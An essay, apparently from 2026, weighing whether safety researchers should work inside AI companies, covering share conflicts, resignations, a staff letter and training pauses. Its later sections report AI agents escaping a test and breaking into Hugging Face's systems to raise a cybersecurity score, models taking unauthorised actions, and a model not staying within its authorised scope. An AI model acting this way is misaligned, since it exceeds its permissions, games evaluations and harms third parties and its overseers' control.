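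A researcher's ideas can also give a company credibility. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who regrets helping to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from how people use them. Brundage thinks this may briefly have made sense, but that the phrase ended up "giving license to sloppiness", because companies used it to defend releasing products with faults they already knew about. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the policy had been a great success, because if people discover that further progress is too dangerous, they will have learned it from deploying models. That is a good defence of deploying models to find unknown problems, but it doesn't answer Brundage's complaint about known faults.

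Some people go further and say that researchers should not publish alignment ideas at all. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build a safe one, and the first group has more money, so it may benefit more from anything published. On this view, researchers should ask whether an idea helps safety more than it helps AI development in general.

Suppose superintelligence will arrive in eight years and safety methods will be ready in ten, which leaves a dangerous gap of two years. If a published idea brings safety methods forward by a year and superintelligence by two months, the gap shrinks to 14 months. If the idea instead brings superintelligence forward by 18 months, the gap grows to 30 months, despite the same one-year gain in safety.

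Several alignment researchers have disputed this. They say that ideas that greatly speed up AI are rare, and that companies ignore most suggestions because they already have too many. They say companies benefit instead from knowing which ideas work. They also think that secrecy would stop people from correcting one another's mistakes, and that nobody can work out how to align AI without thinking about how it works.

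Their reply is more convincing for untested ideas than for results from a large experiment, and researchers can run the largest experiments at AI companies. An employee who kept her results from the public would still give them to her employer. Anyone who accepts the argument for secrecy therefore has an even stronger reason not to take the job.

### Shares and loyalty

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Carlsmith's work might lead him to conclude that Claude was unsafe, and a reader who commented on his essay asked why he should stand to lose huge sums if he said so. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

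Another Anthropic employee said the value of his shares barely affected his decisions, and he worried more about his social circle and the status of his job. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. He agreed that outsiders needn't take his word for it.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. According to another employee's comment, Anthropic matches donations by its relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their shares, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million. Even a completely unselfish employee therefore has a reason to want the company to prosper. The sums have also grown. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

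Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026 after almost two years, thinks that good intentions can distort judgement too. He had trained AI to use computers and then led a team that built research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that employees who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors will see keeping it ahead as a way of helping humanity, which makes it easier for them to give up a safety principle for the sake of the race. He adds that they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because the better its intentions are, the weaker their excuse for racing.

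Zarkesh says he realised only after he left how much of this reasoning he had done himself. People who leave have motives too, since they want to believe they were right to go. But he gives Anthropic considerable credit for its research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, which makes his letter more persuasive than a simple denunciation.

### Why people resigned

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives support an idealistic team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. When team members protest, the company breaks up the team and announces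 that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that more researchers responsible for safeguards had publicly quit leading AI companies within one week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and said the world was in "peril".

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July because he thought its agreement with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had first tried to change the agreement. He reportedly got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent managers a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that these commitments aren't binding.

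The best-known resignation was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic in early September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a model, not on safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his note. In it, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI don't grasp what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic do but race to get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

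David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He told an interviewer that the company kept warning about dangerous models while continuing to train and release them. He wanted it to run more like an airport or a nuclear power plant, and said that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. But Joshua Achiam, a colleague, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct".

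These people had different complaints. A company could address Leike's and Robinson's by giving safety more money and authority, and Turner's by changing a contract. Coxon objected to the race itself, which no single company can end. Infobae counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, but these include managers of operations and products, so the total is a poor measure of how many left over safety.

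Resignations also give a one-sided picture of what insiders achieve. A researcher who persuades her managers to fix a problem has less reason to leave, and may not be free to say what she changed. An investigator could ask safety staff which decisions they had changed, then ask their managers separately, since people tend to overestimate their own influence.

Some safety researchers speak publicly about the risks of AI while working at AI companies. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the risk of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Carlsmith had also negotiated the freedom to publish without approval unless he was writing about his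 own work at Anthropic. Junior staff may not feel as free to speak as these three.

Leaving an AI company can have a large effect on the public. Attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to the newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that many people respect the opinions of former employees. Coxon had worked for two companies, so he could speak about both from experience. But someone who takes a job in order to warn the public later can usually do so only once, and may wait too long for proof that will convince everyone.

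### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic at the time, blames competitive pressure for the change.

Anthropic's staff should have had a better chance than any other company's of making their employer keep such a promise. Carlsmith had written a few months earlier that the company might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and that he wished he were more confident it would. The removal of the promise gave him less reason for confidence.

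But some of the safety staff may have agreed with the change rather than lost an argument over it. Holden Karnofsky, who said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, had explained in an interview that before pausing a model that might be dangerous, he would ask what a pause would accomplish, including whether governments and other companies would act in response or laugh and carry on. Someone who thinks this way might oppose any fixed promise to stop. Outsiders would need the drafts and the comments on them to tell whether insiders resisted the change, supported it or softened it.

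### A letter the companies endorsed

On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter of all entries were anonymous.

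Many of the letter's signatories were senior. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they included executives, including Amodei. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes endorsements from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The post also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

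Insiders clearly produced the letter, and outsiders could not have sent the same message with the same authority. The letter is weaker evidence that worried staff can influence their employers, because the employers agreed with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Google's employees had asked their company to give up its Project Maven contract, but the insiders behind this letter asked the government to act, which required little sacrifice from their companies.

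Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter played down the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, he said, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. In reply, thezvi said that milder wording had attracted more signatures, including those of people who would never have signed a demand to stop.

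The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. The incident may have persuaded more people to sign, but it didn't inspire the idea, since in June Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. President Trump, the person best able to grant the letter's main request, has since dismissed the need for any slowdown.

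### Pauses and a shelved model

The July incident best explains OpenAI's first pause. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. By 30 July, Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The staff letter was only two days old then, so it can't have been the main cause, although employees may already have been pressing for a pause in private.

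Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. Nolan reported in September that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated, partly in response to the growing concern expressed in the letter. Safety staff could have mattered even if they didn't start the pauses, because somebody had to recognise how serious the incidents were and decide what to fix. But the pauses were limited. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

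In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of 2026 in which work inside a company seems to have held back a product. Without those tests, managers might not have known about the fault.

The decision still doesn't show that the company needed people who feared a catastrophe. A model that exceeds its instructions is also bad for business, and after the escape involving Hugging Face, another would have been extremely embarrassing. A manager who cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Reports of the test results alone can't show how much safety staff, lawyers or fear of regulators influenced it.

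The interruption was also fairly short. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released another model, Astra 6.2, by late November. Shelving the previous model protected the public only to the extent that OpenAI had fixed the fault by then.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection against model theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

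*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. If they stay there, this may matter more than the six-week delay in pretraining. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company is still making progress. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors.

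This is the best evidence from 2026 for working inside AI companies, because Anthropic made a real sacrifice without a new accident forcing it to. It also partly fulfilled Carlsmith's hopes. But by then Coxon had resigned, public concern had grown, and Amodei had spent two months calling for the industry to slow down. If he had changed nothing at his own company, critics would have called him a hypocrite. If his statement is accurate, it rules out an incident as the direct cause, but it doesn't show how much his staff, outside pressure or his own views influenced the decision.

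A company that delays its own work slows the most advanced AI only if its competitors don't overtake it. Companies that want to slow down together need a shared way to measure progress. In November OpenAI published figures on how well successive models predict text and proposed using them to set a common pace. Zarkesh welcomed this as a gesture of good faith, because companies guard such figures closely, but he warned that OpenAI might favour a measure that suits it. The figures are only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safety filters affect what a model does. A government that wanted to check the figures would need help from people who have worked inside these companies, or from outside evaluators the companies let in.
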